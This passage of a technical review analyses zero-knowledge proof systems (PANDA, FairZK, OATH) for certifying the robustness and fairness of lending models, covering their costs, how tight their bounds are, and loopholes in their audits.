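If p is inside the interval, the first factor is positive, so the test passes only if the line isn't below σ at p. If p is beyond u, the first factor is negative, so the test passes if the line isn't above σ at p, and CROWN's lines always meet this condition. For tanh between −1.5 and 0.2, p is about 0.68, where the line is at 0.51 and tanh is at 0.59, so the product (−0.48) × (−0.08) is positive. The left-hand point needs no special treatment, because CROWN's upper lines pass the ordinary test there even when the point is outside the interval.

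### What the proofs cost

Zhong and colleagues ran each test on one core of an AMD EPYC 9575F processor, with up to 72 gigabytes of memory. They used digit-recognition networks trained on the MNIST dataset, two networks that classify text, one that picks safe actions for a lunar lander, and FairProof's Adult (8,2) network. These are ten of the 21 networks they tested:

| Task and hidden layers | Activation | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size | Inputs certified |
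|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 × 20 | ReLU | 22.8 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 97 |
| Digits, 1 × 1,024 | ReLU | 41.7 s | 1.7 s | 4 MB | 98 |
| Digits, 2 × 1,024 | ReLU | 101.6 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 98 |
| Digits, 3 × 1,024 | ReLU | 226.1 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 100 |
| Digits, 3 × 1,024 | sigmoid | 327.5 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 97 |
| Digits, 3 × 1,024 | tanh | 333.9 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 99 |
| Medical queries, 1 × 128 | ReLU | 23.0 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 54 |
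| Human or robot text, 1 × 128 | ReLU | 20.3 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 3 |
| Lunar lander, 2 × 64 | ReLU | 36.6 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB | 18 |
| Adult (8,2) | ReLU | 34.9 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB | 1 |

The last column counts successes among 100 inputs, except that the digit tests excluded images the network misclassified and the Adult test used a single input. The paper doesn't state the radii, so a high count could just mean the radius was small.

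For networks with three layers of 1,024 units, or 2.9 million parameters, the paper's headline figures are 5 minutes to prove and 10 seconds to verify. The ReLU version takes less than 4 minutes to prove, while the sigmoid and tanh versions take about 5.5 minutes to prove and 14 seconds to verify. A bank that used the ReLU version and refused a thousand people a day would need about three processor cores to generate the proofs. At 17 megabytes, the proofs are much larger than ExpProof's or FairProof's, but most applicants could download them.

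CROWN takes 0.44 seconds for the ReLU version, and proving takes about 500 times as long. Verification takes more than 20 times as long as CROWN, so an auditor who was allowed to see the weights would finish sooner by running CROWN directly.

On the Adult network, PANDA took 34.9 seconds to generate a proof and FairProof took 66, although FairProof's proof was much smaller (19 kilobytes) and faster to verify (0.02 seconds). These times are weak evidence of which is faster, because FairProof's proving time varies greatly between applicants. Zhong and colleagues also had to rewrite FairProof's offline phase because its code was never released.

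A more serious problem with the timings is that the software that produced them isn't zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues used simpler variants of the cryptographic components that don't hide the weights, and warn against using the program to protect a confidential model. They estimate that the full versions would increase proving time by a small constant factor. Even a factor of two would cancel PANDA's lead over FairProof on the Adult network, but it would hardly matter for the large networks, which FairProof can't handle.

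Quantization leaves another gap, because an accepted proof shows that the rounded numbers pass every check, but Zhong and colleagues haven't proved that this makes even the quantized network robust. PANDA rounds down when it rescales a number, so an upper bound may end up slightly too low. The bounds differed from CROWN's by well under 1% on most of the ReLU networks, by 6.3% on the largest tanh network and by 12.6% on the Adult network, which used 8 bits of precision instead of 14. PANDA accepted every claim that CROWN had certified. An applicant should worry about false certificates, but the experiments don't show how often rounding might produce them because they didn't include any claims that CROWN had rejected.

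### Robustness is not yet fairness

Zhong and colleagues present PANDA as a system for proving both robustness and fairness, but the paper contains no separate encoding for fairness. Its definition applies the same ε to every feature. If the bank records an applicant's group as 0 or 1 and ε is 0.1, the certificate for someone in group 0 covers only group values from −0.1 to 0.1. This excludes everyone in group 1, so the bank could treat that group however it liked. Unlike PANDA, FairProof computes a separate radius for every combination of sensitive values.

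The evaluation's only fairness benchmark is one test on the Adult network, and the networks with millions of parameters all recognize digits. The paper doesn't say what radius the Adult test used or whether gender could vary, so the test shows that PANDA runs on the network but not that the network treats men and women alike.

PANDA could probably prove individual fairness with a small change. The bank would let the group vary over its whole range, from 0 to 1, and the other features by up to ε. If the earlier loan model, 0.5 × income − 0.25 × debt, includes a bonus of 0.3 for group B, the applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2 can score at most 1.5 + 0.75ε + 0.3 in this neighbourhood. This stays below 2 for any ε below about 0.27, so she would get a certificate for those values. With a bonus of 1, the highest score would exceed 2 for every ε, so she would correctly get no certificate.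 FairProof's published method misses this case.

The wider range would also include people who don't exist, such as someone halfway between the two groups. If the bank recorded race in five yes/no columns, the range would include people who belonged to all five categories at once. CROWN might fail because of one of these impossible people. The bank could avoid this by making a separate proof for each combination of sensitive values, always for the decision the applicant actually received. With 20 combinations and the largest ReLU network, this would take about 75 minutes per applicant.

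### When a certificate fails

CROWN certified only 3 of the 100 inputs for the network that distinguishes human text from robot text. For each of the other 97, either a nearby input gets a different decision or the bounds were too loose to rule that out. CROWN can't determine which, and PANDA inherits this limitation. A bank's failure to produce a certificate therefore doesn't show that its model is unfair, and a regulator who treated every failure as a violation would penalize some banks whose models are fair.

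The bounds tend to get looser as the radius grows. If a unit's input ranges from −2 to 4 instead of from −1 to 2, the upper line's largest error doubles from 2/3 to 4/3. Depth has a similar effect, because loose bounds in one layer widen the input ranges in the next. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on digits, the average certified change per pixel was 0.026 for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and 0.010 for one with three. The deeper network may also be less robust, which could explain some of this drop.

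Some certificates that fail can succeed with better lines. By choosing the slope of the lower line separately for each unit, Zhang and colleagues certified larger radii than an earlier method did for the same networks, by about 20% on one digit network and 26% on a deeper network for colour images. In the example with the loan amount, a slope of 0.5 gives the bound 1.5 + a − 2 × 0.5a = 1.5, which is exact and certifies the refusal at any radius. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for such slopes, and PANDA could accept them by checking that each one is between 0 and 1. Whether an applicant gets a certificate can therefore depend on how much effort the bank puts into finding good slopes.

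*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) proposes a probabilistic proof based on verifiable randomness. Testing random neighbours could show, without bounds on the network, that nearly all neighbours get the same decision, but it could miss a small group that the model treats differently.

One counterexample, such as a man and a woman with the same finances who receive different decisions, is enough to prove that a model is unfair to someone. Two proofs of inference against the same commitment would establish the counterexample, even for a very large network. The bank has little reason to look for such a pair, so an auditor would need permission to send it test applications.

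## FairZK: bounding a group gap from the weights and population statistics

Each FairProof or PANDA proof covers one applicant. A bound on the gap between two groups applies to the whole model, so a single proof can serve everyone. The obvious way to prove one is to run the committed model on every record in an audit dataset, prove each result and compare the groups. For the Adult dataset, this takes 45,222 proofs of inference, and the result covers only the people in the dataset.

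*FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between groups without using individual records. It computes the bound from the model's weights and two statistics for each feature: the difference between the groups' averages, and the largest distance between anyone's value and their own group's average. It needs no proofs of inference, and the bound holds for every population with those statistics.

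### The bound for logistic regression

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum z = w·x of the features and turns it into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Write δ for the list of differences between the groups' averages and Δ for the list of largest distances. The bound then takes three steps:

1. Because z is a weighted sum, its average in group A differs from its average in group B by exactly w·δ.
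2. Nobody's z is further from their group's average than |w|·Δ, where |w| holds the absolute values of the weights.
3. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than L = 0.25, so a change in z changes the score by at most a quarter as much.

The scores at the two average values of z therefore differ by at most L|w·δ|. The average of a group's scores isn't quite the score at its average z, because the sigmoid is curved, but the two differ by at most L(|w|·Δ). Allowing for this once in each group gives

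gap in average scores ≤ L|w·δ| + 2L(|w|·Δ).

Suppose a bank uses income and debt with weights w = (0.8, −0.2). Group A is slightly ahead of group B on both, with δ = (0.1, 0.3), and nobody is more than 1 away from their group's average on either feature, so Δ = (1, 1). Then w·δ = 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 and |w|·Δ = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the bound is

0.25 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.505.

Only 0.005 of this comes from the difference between the groups. The other 0.5 comes from the spread within each group and would be there even if the two groups were identical.

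The true gap must be much smaller. Within a group, people above the average offset people below it, but the bound adds up the deviations as if they all raised scores in group A and all lowered them in group B. Direct calculation for this example shows that the gap in average scores stays below 0.05 however incomes and debts are distributed within these limits, so the bound is at least ten times too large.

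The formula also limits the difference in score between *any* member of one group and *any* member of the other, which is much more demanding than limiting the gap between averages. If a member of group A has the highest possible z and a member of group B has the lowest, their sums differ by 0.02 + 2 = 2.02, and a quarter of that is again 0.505. A model can therefore get a small value only if it gives nearly everyone nearly the same score, which a lender does not want.

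For logistic regression, some of the slack is easy to remove, because the derivation still works if Δ is the average distance from the group's mean instead of the largest. If people are spread evenly over the permitted range, the average distance is 0.5 and the bound falls to 0.255.

### Layer by layer through a network

For a neural network, FairZK repeats the argument at every layer. Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the layers' weight matrices. The number D_ℓ limits the distance between the two groups' average outputs at layer ℓ, and the list S_ℓ limits how far each unit's input can be from its group's average. They start at D₀ = ‖δ‖ and S₁ = |W₁|Δ and then follow

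S_ℓ = L|W_ℓ|S_(ℓ−1) for every layer after the first, and

D_ℓ = L‖W_ℓ‖D_(ℓ−1) + 2L‖S_ℓ‖.

Here ‖W_ℓ‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. L is 0.25 for sigmoid units and 1 for ReLU. Zhang and colleagues call the value at the last layer the fairness score and use the same name for the logistic-regression bound.

FairZK's proof of the rule for S_ℓ wrongly assumes that an activation function leaves each person at most L times as far from the group's average as before. This fails for someone who was exactly average, because their output generally differs from the group's average output. The rule is still correct for sigmoid and ReLU because these functions never decrease, which ensures that the largest distance in the group is at most L times what it was.

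A small sigmoid network shows how the slack builds up. Its two hidden units have weights (0.8, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.8), its output unit has weights (1, −1), and the population statistics are the same as before.

| | Spread | Limit on the group difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | S₁ = (1, 1) | D₁ = 0.25 × 1 × 0.316 + 0.5 × 1.414 = 0.786 |
| Output | S₂ = 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5 | D₂ = 0.25 × 1.414 × 0.786 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.528 |

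Sigmoid units output values between 0 and 1, so this network's final sum lies between −1 and 1 and its score between 0.27 and 0.73. The scores of any two people, from any population, can therefore differ by at most 0.46, which is less than the bound of 0.53.

The method also ignores cancellation between terms of opposite sign. In the logistic regression example, the contributions of income and debt to w·δ nearly cancelled, giving 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02. A bound based on the spectral norm uses only the lengths of w and δ, so it would give 0.82 × 0.32 = 0.26. The absolute values in |W_ℓ| have a similar effect on the spread, and each layer multiplies the excess from the one before.

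Even so, FairZK improves on the bound it adapts from *FairGAT* (2023), a method for training fairer graph networks. That earlier bound needs the spread of the intermediate values at every layer, which the provider would have to get by running the model on data. FairZK derives this spread from the weights. It also removes from the bound a factor equal to the square root of the layer's width, which is 11.3 for 128 units.

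### Proving a spectral norm

The spectral norm of W is the hardest part to prove. It equals the square root of the largest eigenvalue of A = WWᵀ. An eigenvector of A is a direction that A stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Computing all the eigenvalues of an F × F matrix inside a circuit takes work proportional to F³.

As in ExpProof's check of the linear fit, the provider does the computation elsewhere and the proof only checks the answer. The provider supplies all the eigenvalues, arranged on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, and all the eigenvectors, as the columns of V. The proof then checks two equations:

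A = VΛVᵀ + E and VVᵀ = I + E′.

The matrices E and E′ absorb rounding errors. Without these matrices, even an honest provider would fail, because the rounded eigenvectors rarely satisfy the equations exactly. A lookup argument shows that all entries of both matrices are small. Random tests similar to Freivalds' protocol check the matrix products, so the provider's work grows with F² instead of F³. Finally, the proof identifies the largest eigenvalue and checks its square root.

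The second equation requires the eigenvectors to have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so that A has eigenvalues 9 and 1. A dishonest provider could submit the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1), both with eigenvalue 1. These satisfy the first equation exactly and would let the provider claim a spectral norm of 1 instead of 3. They fail the second equation because (3, 0) has length 3.

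The tolerance must be public and must shrink as layers get wider. Zhang and colleagues prove that the supplied eigenvalues are close to the true ones if E and E′ are small as whole matrices, but the lookup argument limits only their individual entries. With 4,096 units and a tolerance of 0.0001 per entry, E′ alone could allow a true eigenvalue 41% above the reported one, and therefore a spectral norm about 19% higher.

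The special protocol for the eigenvalue computation was 5.7 times as fast as a general-purpose implementation in *gnark* for a matrix of size 128, and 1,045 times as fast for one of size 4,096. The *gnark* times are extrapolated from smaller instances.

### Who vouches for the statistics

As in the earlier systems, the provider and the verifier do not trust each other. FairZK has two settings, depending on where δ and Δ come from.

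In one setting, the statistics are public. The provider proves that the weights behind its commitment, combined with the public δ and Δ, give exactly the stated fairness score. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the statistics from reports by bodies such as the US Census Bureau. In the other, the statistics come from a confidential dataset, possibly a third party's. Its owner commits to the data and proves separately that δ and Δ follow from it. The provider never sees the records, so it can't tailor the model to them, and the owner can use the same dataset to test many models.

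Public statistics have the advantage that the bank didn't produce them, but a census doesn't record the sort of feature a lender uses most, such as how often someone was late with a credit-card payment. A bank's applicants also differ from the general population. The largest deviation is an odd statistic to request from a statistical office, because it depends on one person. If incomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the richest person is 50 above the average, the score in the loan example rises from 0.505 to about 20. The bank could avoid this by limiting every feature to a fixed range as part of the committed model. The range would then guarantee Δ, and only the group averages would have to come from an outside source.

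With a private dataset, the commitment fixes the records but doesn't prove that they are genuine or representative. A bank that owns the data or chooses who supplies it can pick records that make its model look fair. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) presents an algorithm that selects a subset of real records so that an unfair decision-maker looks fair, and finds the fraud hard to detect both in theory and in experiments. That paper considers a published benchmark dataset, which outsiders can inspect, whereas a FairZK verifier sees only two lists of numbers. Cheating would also be simpler with FairZK because the spread term dominates the bound. If removing a few unusual people halves Δ, the bound falls from 0.505 to 0.255.

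Luck and colleagues' point about audit datasets applies here too, since soundness covers only the statistics in the statement and doesn't extend to applicants with different ones. But FairZK has one advantage over a test on known records, because there are no individual records for a model to memorize.

The exact score can also leak information. For logistic regression, each score gives the verifier one equation about the secret weights. A regulator who asked for scores by sex, race, age band and region would collect many such equations. Proving only that the score is below a threshold would leak less.

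### Does the score track fairness?

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, a set of 5,278 records about reoffending. The sensitive feature was gender in the first two and ethnicity in COMPAS. For each dataset they trained three logistic regressions and three sigmoid networks with different degrees of fairness. On Adult, for example, the first logistic regression was trained without any fairness technique. The second used spectral normalization, which keeps the norm of the weights at or below 1, and the third also masked the features on which the groups differ most. The table lists the three versions in that order.

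| Data and model | Measured parity gap | Fairness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic | 0.192, 0.074, 0.048 | 10.32, 8.87, 1.17 | 83%, 82%, 79% |
| German, logistic | 0.102, 0.066, 0.021 | 11.74, 10.56, 8.80 | 76%, 72%, 75% |
| COMPAS, logistic | 0.232, 0.153, 0.019 | 8.08, 2.25, 1.18 | 66%, 62%, 53% |
| Adult, network | 0.138, 0.095, 0.007 | 98.37, 56.99, 54.79 | 80%, 79%, 80% |
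| German, network | 0.087, 0.049, 0.014 | 2,021.59, 1,590.23, 301.22 | 75%, 71%, 71% |
| COMPAS, network | 0.249, 0.161, 0.000 | 172.99, 65.43, 9.95 | 67%, 62%, 52% |

All 18 scores are above 1, but a gap between two rates or two average scores can never exceed 1, so none of these bounds rules anything out. If the bank proved that its Adult network had a score of 54.79, the proof would bound the gap at 54.79, but the applicant already knew that it was at most 1.

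Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call tight bounds an open problem. They defend the score as an indicator that they say correlates closely with fairness. In every row, the scores do have the same order as the measured gaps. They are also tighter than the older bound, which was 43.5 to 112.9 times as large for the networks.

I'd expect that ordering from the way the models were made, however, whether or not the score detects unfairness.

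Spectral normalization lowers the score by shrinking the weights, and *FairGAT* uses it to lower its own version of the bound. The experiments therefore compare models that differ mainly in how much the technique lowered their scores. Each row has only three models and no correlation coefficient. Some of the fairest models are also barely useful. The last COMPAS network has a gap of 0.000 and an accuracy of 52%, so it probably gives everyone the same answer.

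The sizes of the scores are even less informative than their order. Between the second and third Adult networks, the measured gap fell by more than 90%, but the score fell by 4%. Across datasets, the fairest German logistic regression has a higher score (8.80) than the least fair COMPAS one (8.08), although its gap is eleven times smaller. Zhang and colleagues claim only that scores are comparable between models with the same architecture and statistics. They suggest dividing the score by the number of layers and dimensions, or publishing reference scores for public models.

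Even with the same architecture and statistics, the order can be wrong. Add the applicant's group to the loan example as a third feature, 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The groups differ by 1 on this feature and there is no spread within either. These two models then get almost the same score:

| Weights (income, debt, group) | Fairness score | Typical true gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|
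| 0.8, −0.2, 0 | 0.505 | about 0.005 |
| 0.4, −0.1, 1 | 0.5025 | about 0.24 |

The last column assumes that people are spread evenly over the permitted range and that the average score is near 0.5. The second model gives group A a large bonus but still gets a slightly better fairness score, because its smaller weights on everyone's finances offset the bonus.

The program committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, raised a similar concern in a review printed with it. The committee found it unclear what the values indicate about how fair a model is. Zhong and colleagues also say that approaches based on aggregated statistics produce weaker bounds than their own.

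### Proving times

If the statement is weak, it is at least fast to prove. These are the proving times on one core of a MacBook Air with an M3 processor:

| Data and model | Inference on every record | OATH | FairZK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic | 5.368 s | 0.962 s | 0.003 s |
| German, logistic | 0.365 s | 0.964 s | 0.006 s |
| COMPAS, logistic | 0.478 s | 0.477 s | 0.005 s |
| Adult, network | 40.28 s | 5.82 s | 0.47 s |
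| German, network | 0.87 s | 3.61 s | 0.28 s |
| COMPAS, network | 1.73 s | 1.69 s | 0.16 s |

The headline range of 3.1 to 1,789 times faster comes from the German network and the Adult logistic regression, both compared with inference on every record. Zhang and colleagues implemented this baseline and a second one, OATH, with the same cryptographic components as FairZK, which makes the comparison fairer than most in this field. For OATH, which measures the gap on clients' queries, they assumed 7,600 inferences and duplicated records where a dataset had too few.

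The comparison is also less fair because the baselines establish the actual gap on real records, or an estimate of it, while FairZK establishes a bound above 1.

The times in the table also exclude the work of proving δ and Δ from a private dataset, which takes another 13.6 seconds for Adult, 0.5 for German and 0.8 for COMPAS. The paper states that FairZK remains faster than both baselines for the networks, but on Adult the total is about 14.1 seconds, more than twice OATH's 5.82. A data owner who reuses the proof for many models would soon recover the extra time.

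For larger networks, the times were:

| Parameters | Layers | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 808,000 | 5 | 3.48 s | 0.49 s | 412 MB |
| 25.2 million | 8 | 51.32 s | 2.97 s | 648 MB |
| 47.3 million | 7 | 342.74 s | 15.77 s | 1,175 MB |

The proof for the largest network took 343 seconds on a laptop. OATH's developers had estimated 115 days for a network of 42.5 million parameters, so Zhang and colleagues report a speedup of four orders of magnitude. The proof is about six times the size of the model stored at four bytes per parameter. Zhang's team attributes this to their commitment scheme, which they chose for its proving speed, and other schemes would give smaller proofs. A bank needs only one such proof per model, so downloading it would be reasonable for a regulator, though not for an applicant using a phone.

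All three networks are far too big for the Adult data and were trained on it only to test speed. The paper doesn't report their fairness scores. A three-layer network already scored between 55 and 98, so a bound built up over seven much wider layers is unlikely to be anywhere near 1.

### A gap in scores is not a gap in decisions

Even a tighter bound on the gap in average scores could allow a large gap in approval rates, because a bank usually approves everyone above a cutoff. If everyone in group A scores 0.51 and everyone in group B scores 0.49, the gap in average scores is 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.5, the bank approves all of group A and none of group B, so the gap in approval rates is 1.

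FairZK would certify such a model with a fairness score far better than any in the experiments. Let z be 0.08 × group − 0.04, where group is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The sigmoid turns this into 0.51 for group A and 0.49 for group B. Because z doesn't vary within either group, the fairness score is 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02.

A bank could do the same with any logistic regression. Dividing all the weights by 100 divides the fairness score by 100, but z keeps its sign, so with a cutoff of 0.5 every decision stays the same. The first Adult model in the experiments would go from a score of 10.32 to 0.10 and keep its parity gap of 0.192. In a neural network, shrinking the last layer's weights is enough. Unless the verifier also checks the scale of the scores, for example against actual repayment rates, the bank can get whatever fairness score it wants.

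The paper equates the difference in average outputs with demographic parity. This is correct if the outputs are decisions of 0 or 1, but the paper's models output sigmoid scores. The derivation can't simply include the cutoff that turns scores into decisions, because it relies on a limit L on how steeply the output can change, and a cutoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.

*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the gap in average scores is never larger than the gap in decisions averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. In the example, the gap in decisions is 1 for cutoffs between 0.49 and 0.51 and 0 for all others, so it averages 0.02. The gap in scores can therefore be small even when the gap in decisions is large at the one cutoff the bank uses. The paper also gives an example with no gap in average scores. One group has four people at 0.4 and one at 0.9, and the other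 has six people at 0.5. Both average 0.5, but a bank that approves scores of 0.5 or more accepts 20% of the first group and 100% of the second.

Researchers who train fair models have the same difficulty because they often replace decisions with scores to make optimization easier. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) plotted the true gap in decisions and its usual substitutes for a family of simple classifiers, and the substitutes did not reproduce the gap accurately.

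The average score is the right quantity to compare in some cases, such as when an insurer sets premiums in proportion to the score. A limit on the gap in average scores then also limits the gap in average premiums, and shrinking the weights would change what customers pay. For approvals and refusals, the proof has to account for which side of the cutoff people fall on. Group averages and largest deviations don't contain that information, so the provider has to go back to individual records and proofs of inference.

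## OATH: measuring a group gap on the queries clients send

OATH measures the gap in approval rates on decisions that a bank has made. The bank commits to its model, answers applications for a while, and then proves to an auditor that its approval rates for two groups differed by no more than a public threshold. It has to prove only a few thousand of the decisions, which the auditor picks at random. The applications arrive after the commitment, so the bank can't tailor the model to them. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) call the result an online fairness certificate. Their 2024 version, *OATH*, divides the work into certification, query answering and an audit.

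### From certification to audit

During certification, the bank commits to a model, a calibration dataset, and a separate cutoff for each group. It can train the model however it likes, and it normally chooses the dataset itself. It then proves the model's decision on every record in the dataset, counts each group's approvals inside the proof, and shows that the gap is at most the threshold.

The bank searches for the cutoffs outside the proof. *OATH* recommends a method that equalizes the groups' error rates, which doesn't necessarily equalize their approval rates. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are good borrowers, and the bank approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in both groups. It then approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B, a gap of 0.12. If the threshold is 0.10, the bank has to look for other cutoffs.

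Separate cutoffs conflict with individual fairness. If the cutoff is 0.50 for group A and 0.44 for group B, someone with a score of 0.47 gets the loan only if they are in group B. FairProof's definition of fairness rules out this difference, but OATH uses separate cutoffs.

Once the bank has a certified model, it handles each application as follows:

1. The applicant and the bank jointly generate a random number r.
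2. She sends the bank her data and a signature on the data and r.
3. The bank checks her signature, runs the model and returns the decision, with its own signature on the data, r and the decision.
4. She checks the bank's signature and sends the auditor a hash of the data, r and the decision.

The hash works as a commitment, with r as its random number. Afterwards, the parties hold the following:

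| Party | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Applicant | her data, r, the decision and the bank's signature |
| Bank | the model, her data, r, the decision and her signature |
| Auditor | the commitment to the model and the hash |

The signatures let the auditor settle disputes. An applicant who dislikes her decision could send a false hash to make the bank look dishonest, but she couldn't produce the bank's signature on the false version. Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness*, point out that settling a dispute reveals the applicant's data to the auditor.

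For the audit, the bank commits to its records of all the applications and proves that the gap across all of them is within the threshold. This proof takes little computation because it only counts recorded decisions. The auditor then draws a random sample from each group, and for each sampled record the bank has to prove that the committed model returns the recorded decision and that the record matches the applicant's hash. The first check fails if the bank used another model and recorded its answers truthfully, and the second fails if the bank recorded the committed model's answers instead of the ones it gave. The bank must commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will sample, because otherwise it could falsify only the records that won't be checked.

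### Why a few thousand checks are enough

If a share q of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − q. The probability that k random checks all miss the false records is therefore

(1 − q)^k.

OATH samples without repeats, which can only lower this probability. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of applications, so a bank with ten million applicants needs no more checks than one with a hundred thousand.

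Suppose a bank has 100,000 applicants in each group and approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. The gap is 0.18 and the threshold is 0.15. To pass, the bank could record 3,000 refused members of group B as approved, falsifying 3% of that group's records. A hundred checks in group B would miss all the false records with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 3,800 checks, the probability is about 1 in 10⁵⁰.

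The bank could also divide the false records between the groups. To change the gap by ε, it has to falsify shares of the two groups that add up to at least ε, so in at least one group the share is ε/2 or more. With ν checks in each group, the bank therefore escapes with a probability of at most

(1 − ε/2)^ν.

In their experiments, Franzese and colleagues used 7,600 checks, or 3,800 per group. The formula gives these limits on the probability of escaping:

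| Change in the gap (ε) | 1,000 checks per group | 3,800 checks per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67% | 0.00000053% |
| 0.005 | 8.2% | 0.0074% |
| 0.0025 | 29% | 0.86% |

The last column matches the experimental section of *OATH*. An earlier passage in the paper gives the same tiny probability for ε = 0.01 but with ν = 1,000, which must be a mistake.

The bound is also looser than necessary because it includes the checks from only one group. The bank has to avoid detection in both groups' samples, so the exponent can be 2ν. Half as many checks (1,900 per group) would then be enough for the guarantees in the last column.

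Sampling each group separately matters when one of them is small. If group B makes up 1% of applicants, a random sample of 7,600 from all applicants would contain only about 76 of its members. A bank that falsified 5% of group B's records would then have about a 2% chance of escaping detection. With 3,800 checks in group B, it would have practically no chance.

The theorem in *OATH* defines ε as the difference between the measured gap and the gap the committed model would have produced. A bank that decides with model A but records the answers of the committed model B does not change ε, so the theorem offers no protection against this. The derivation works equally well if ε is instead the difference between the measured gap and the gap in the decisions people received, which is the gap applicants care about.

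### A loophole for small groups

The bank can also falsify an applicant's group. This changes the sizes of the groups and also which sample the false record can end up in. *OATH* dismisses this case in one sentence of its proof, stating that only the group sizes change.

Suppose 990,000 applicants belong to group A and 10,000 to group B, with approval rates of 46% and 30%. The bank relabels 500 refused members of group B as members of group A. Group B's rate rises to 3,000 / 9,500, or 31.6%, and the gap falls from 0.160 to 0.144, below a threshold of 0.15. The false records make up 0.05% of the records labelled A, so 3,800 checks of those records miss all the false ones about 15% of the time. According to the theorem, such a miss should happen less than once in ten trillion audits.

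Rathi and colleagues describe a version of OATH in which clients commit to their sensitive attributes along with their queries, and the audit checks these attributes. This closes the loophole if the check covers every record rather than a sample.

### What the audit tells one applicant

The applicant doesn't receive a proof with her decision. In a group of 500,000, the auditor has a 0.76% chance of sampling her record. A bank that mistreated ten particular people in that group would go undetected about 93% of the time. The audit gives her only a statistical assurance about her group. If more than about one in 800 of the group's records had been false, the audit would have had a more than 99% chance of finding a false record.

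She also has to trust the auditor. Anyone can check the proofs that ExpProof and FairProof produce, but OATH's audit runs between the bank and one auditor who holds a secret key. In the underlying commitments, which Rathi and colleagues explain, the auditor picks secret numbers Δ and K, and the bank receives the tag M = K + Δ·x for its value x. Suppose Δ = 17 and K = 30, and x is 0 for a refusal and 1 for an approval. A refusal has the tag 30, and to pass it off as an approval the bank would need the tag 47, which it can't compute without Δ. The auditor can compute both tags, so a transcript of the audit proves nothing to anyone else. Franzese and colleagues assume that the auditor doesn't collude with the bank.

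### What the experiments cost

Franzese and colleagues ran all three parties on one MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip. They tested logistic regression and a small neural network with layers of 20, 10 and 2 units. These are some of the times, with 7,600 checks per audit:

| Data | Certification, logistic | Audit, logistic | Certification, network | Audit, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 157 s | 4,985 s | 4,993 s | 5,875 s |
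| Credit | 154 s | 5,004 s | 4,612 s | 6,192 s |
| German | 12 s | 5,081 s | 288 s | 7,396 s |

An audit takes between 1.4 and 2.1 hours, which would be acceptable once a month. The applicant waits about 0.23 seconds for her signed decision, mostly because of the back-and-forth messages.

The audits of the two models take similar times because most of the work is proving that the record matches the hash, which doesn't depend on the model. On the Adult data, the logistic regression audit takes about 0.66 seconds per check, nearly all of it spent on this proof, and the network adds only about 0.12 seconds. A hash that is easier to prove, such as the Poseidon function in ExpProof, might shorten these audits considerably.

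*OATH* reports a 1,343-fold speedup over FairProof on a network with 130 parameters, assuming a million queries. The two systems do different things, however: FairProof produces a proof for each applicant, while OATH gives the auditor one result covering everyone.

The scheme works with any model that outputs a score, as long as there is a way to prove the model's inferences. It also supports other group measures, such as equalized odds, which compares error rates instead of approval rates. But measuring error rates requires knowing who would have repaid, and the bank never finds this out for the people it refuses.

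### Checking the figure of 343,000 seconds

Zhang and colleagues, who developed FairZK, write that OATH reduces the number of proofs from one million to 7,600. They put its proving time at 343,000 seconds for LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with 62,000 parameters, and attribute most of that time to the proofs of inference.

*OATH* gives the figures of 7,600 proofs and 343,000 seconds, but both need some correction. The 7,600 proofs cover only the audit. Certification on a calibration set of 10,358 images takes another 10,358 proofs, for a total of 17,958. The 343,000 seconds include about 230,000 seconds that clients spend waiting for answers (a million clients at 0.23 seconds each), and these waits can overlap. The offline work takes about 113,000 seconds, or 31 hours, and the proofs of inference account for about 106,000 of those seconds (17,958 × 5.9 seconds). They therefore make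 up most of the offline work, but less than a third of the quoted total.

Certification is also optional in principle, because the audit measures the gap on real decisions. Rathi and colleagues describe OATH with only a service phase and an audit phase. Without certification, the LeNet-5 estimate would fall to about 14 hours.

These are estimates. Franzese and colleagues didn't run OATH on LeNet-5 or anything larger. They took the figures for each proof from Mystique, an existing system for proving neural-network inferences.

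### The cost of one proof of inference

Once a model is large enough for the hashes not to matter, the cost of an audit is simply the number of checks times the cost of one proof of inference. FairZK avoids these proofs altogether, but its bound doesn't limit the gap in decisions. The next table multiplies published times for one proof by OATH's 7,600 checks:

| Model | One proof | 7,600 proofs | Basis |
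|---|---|---|---|
| Network with layers of 20, 10 and 2 units | 0.12 s | 15 minutes | difference between OATH's audits, laptop |
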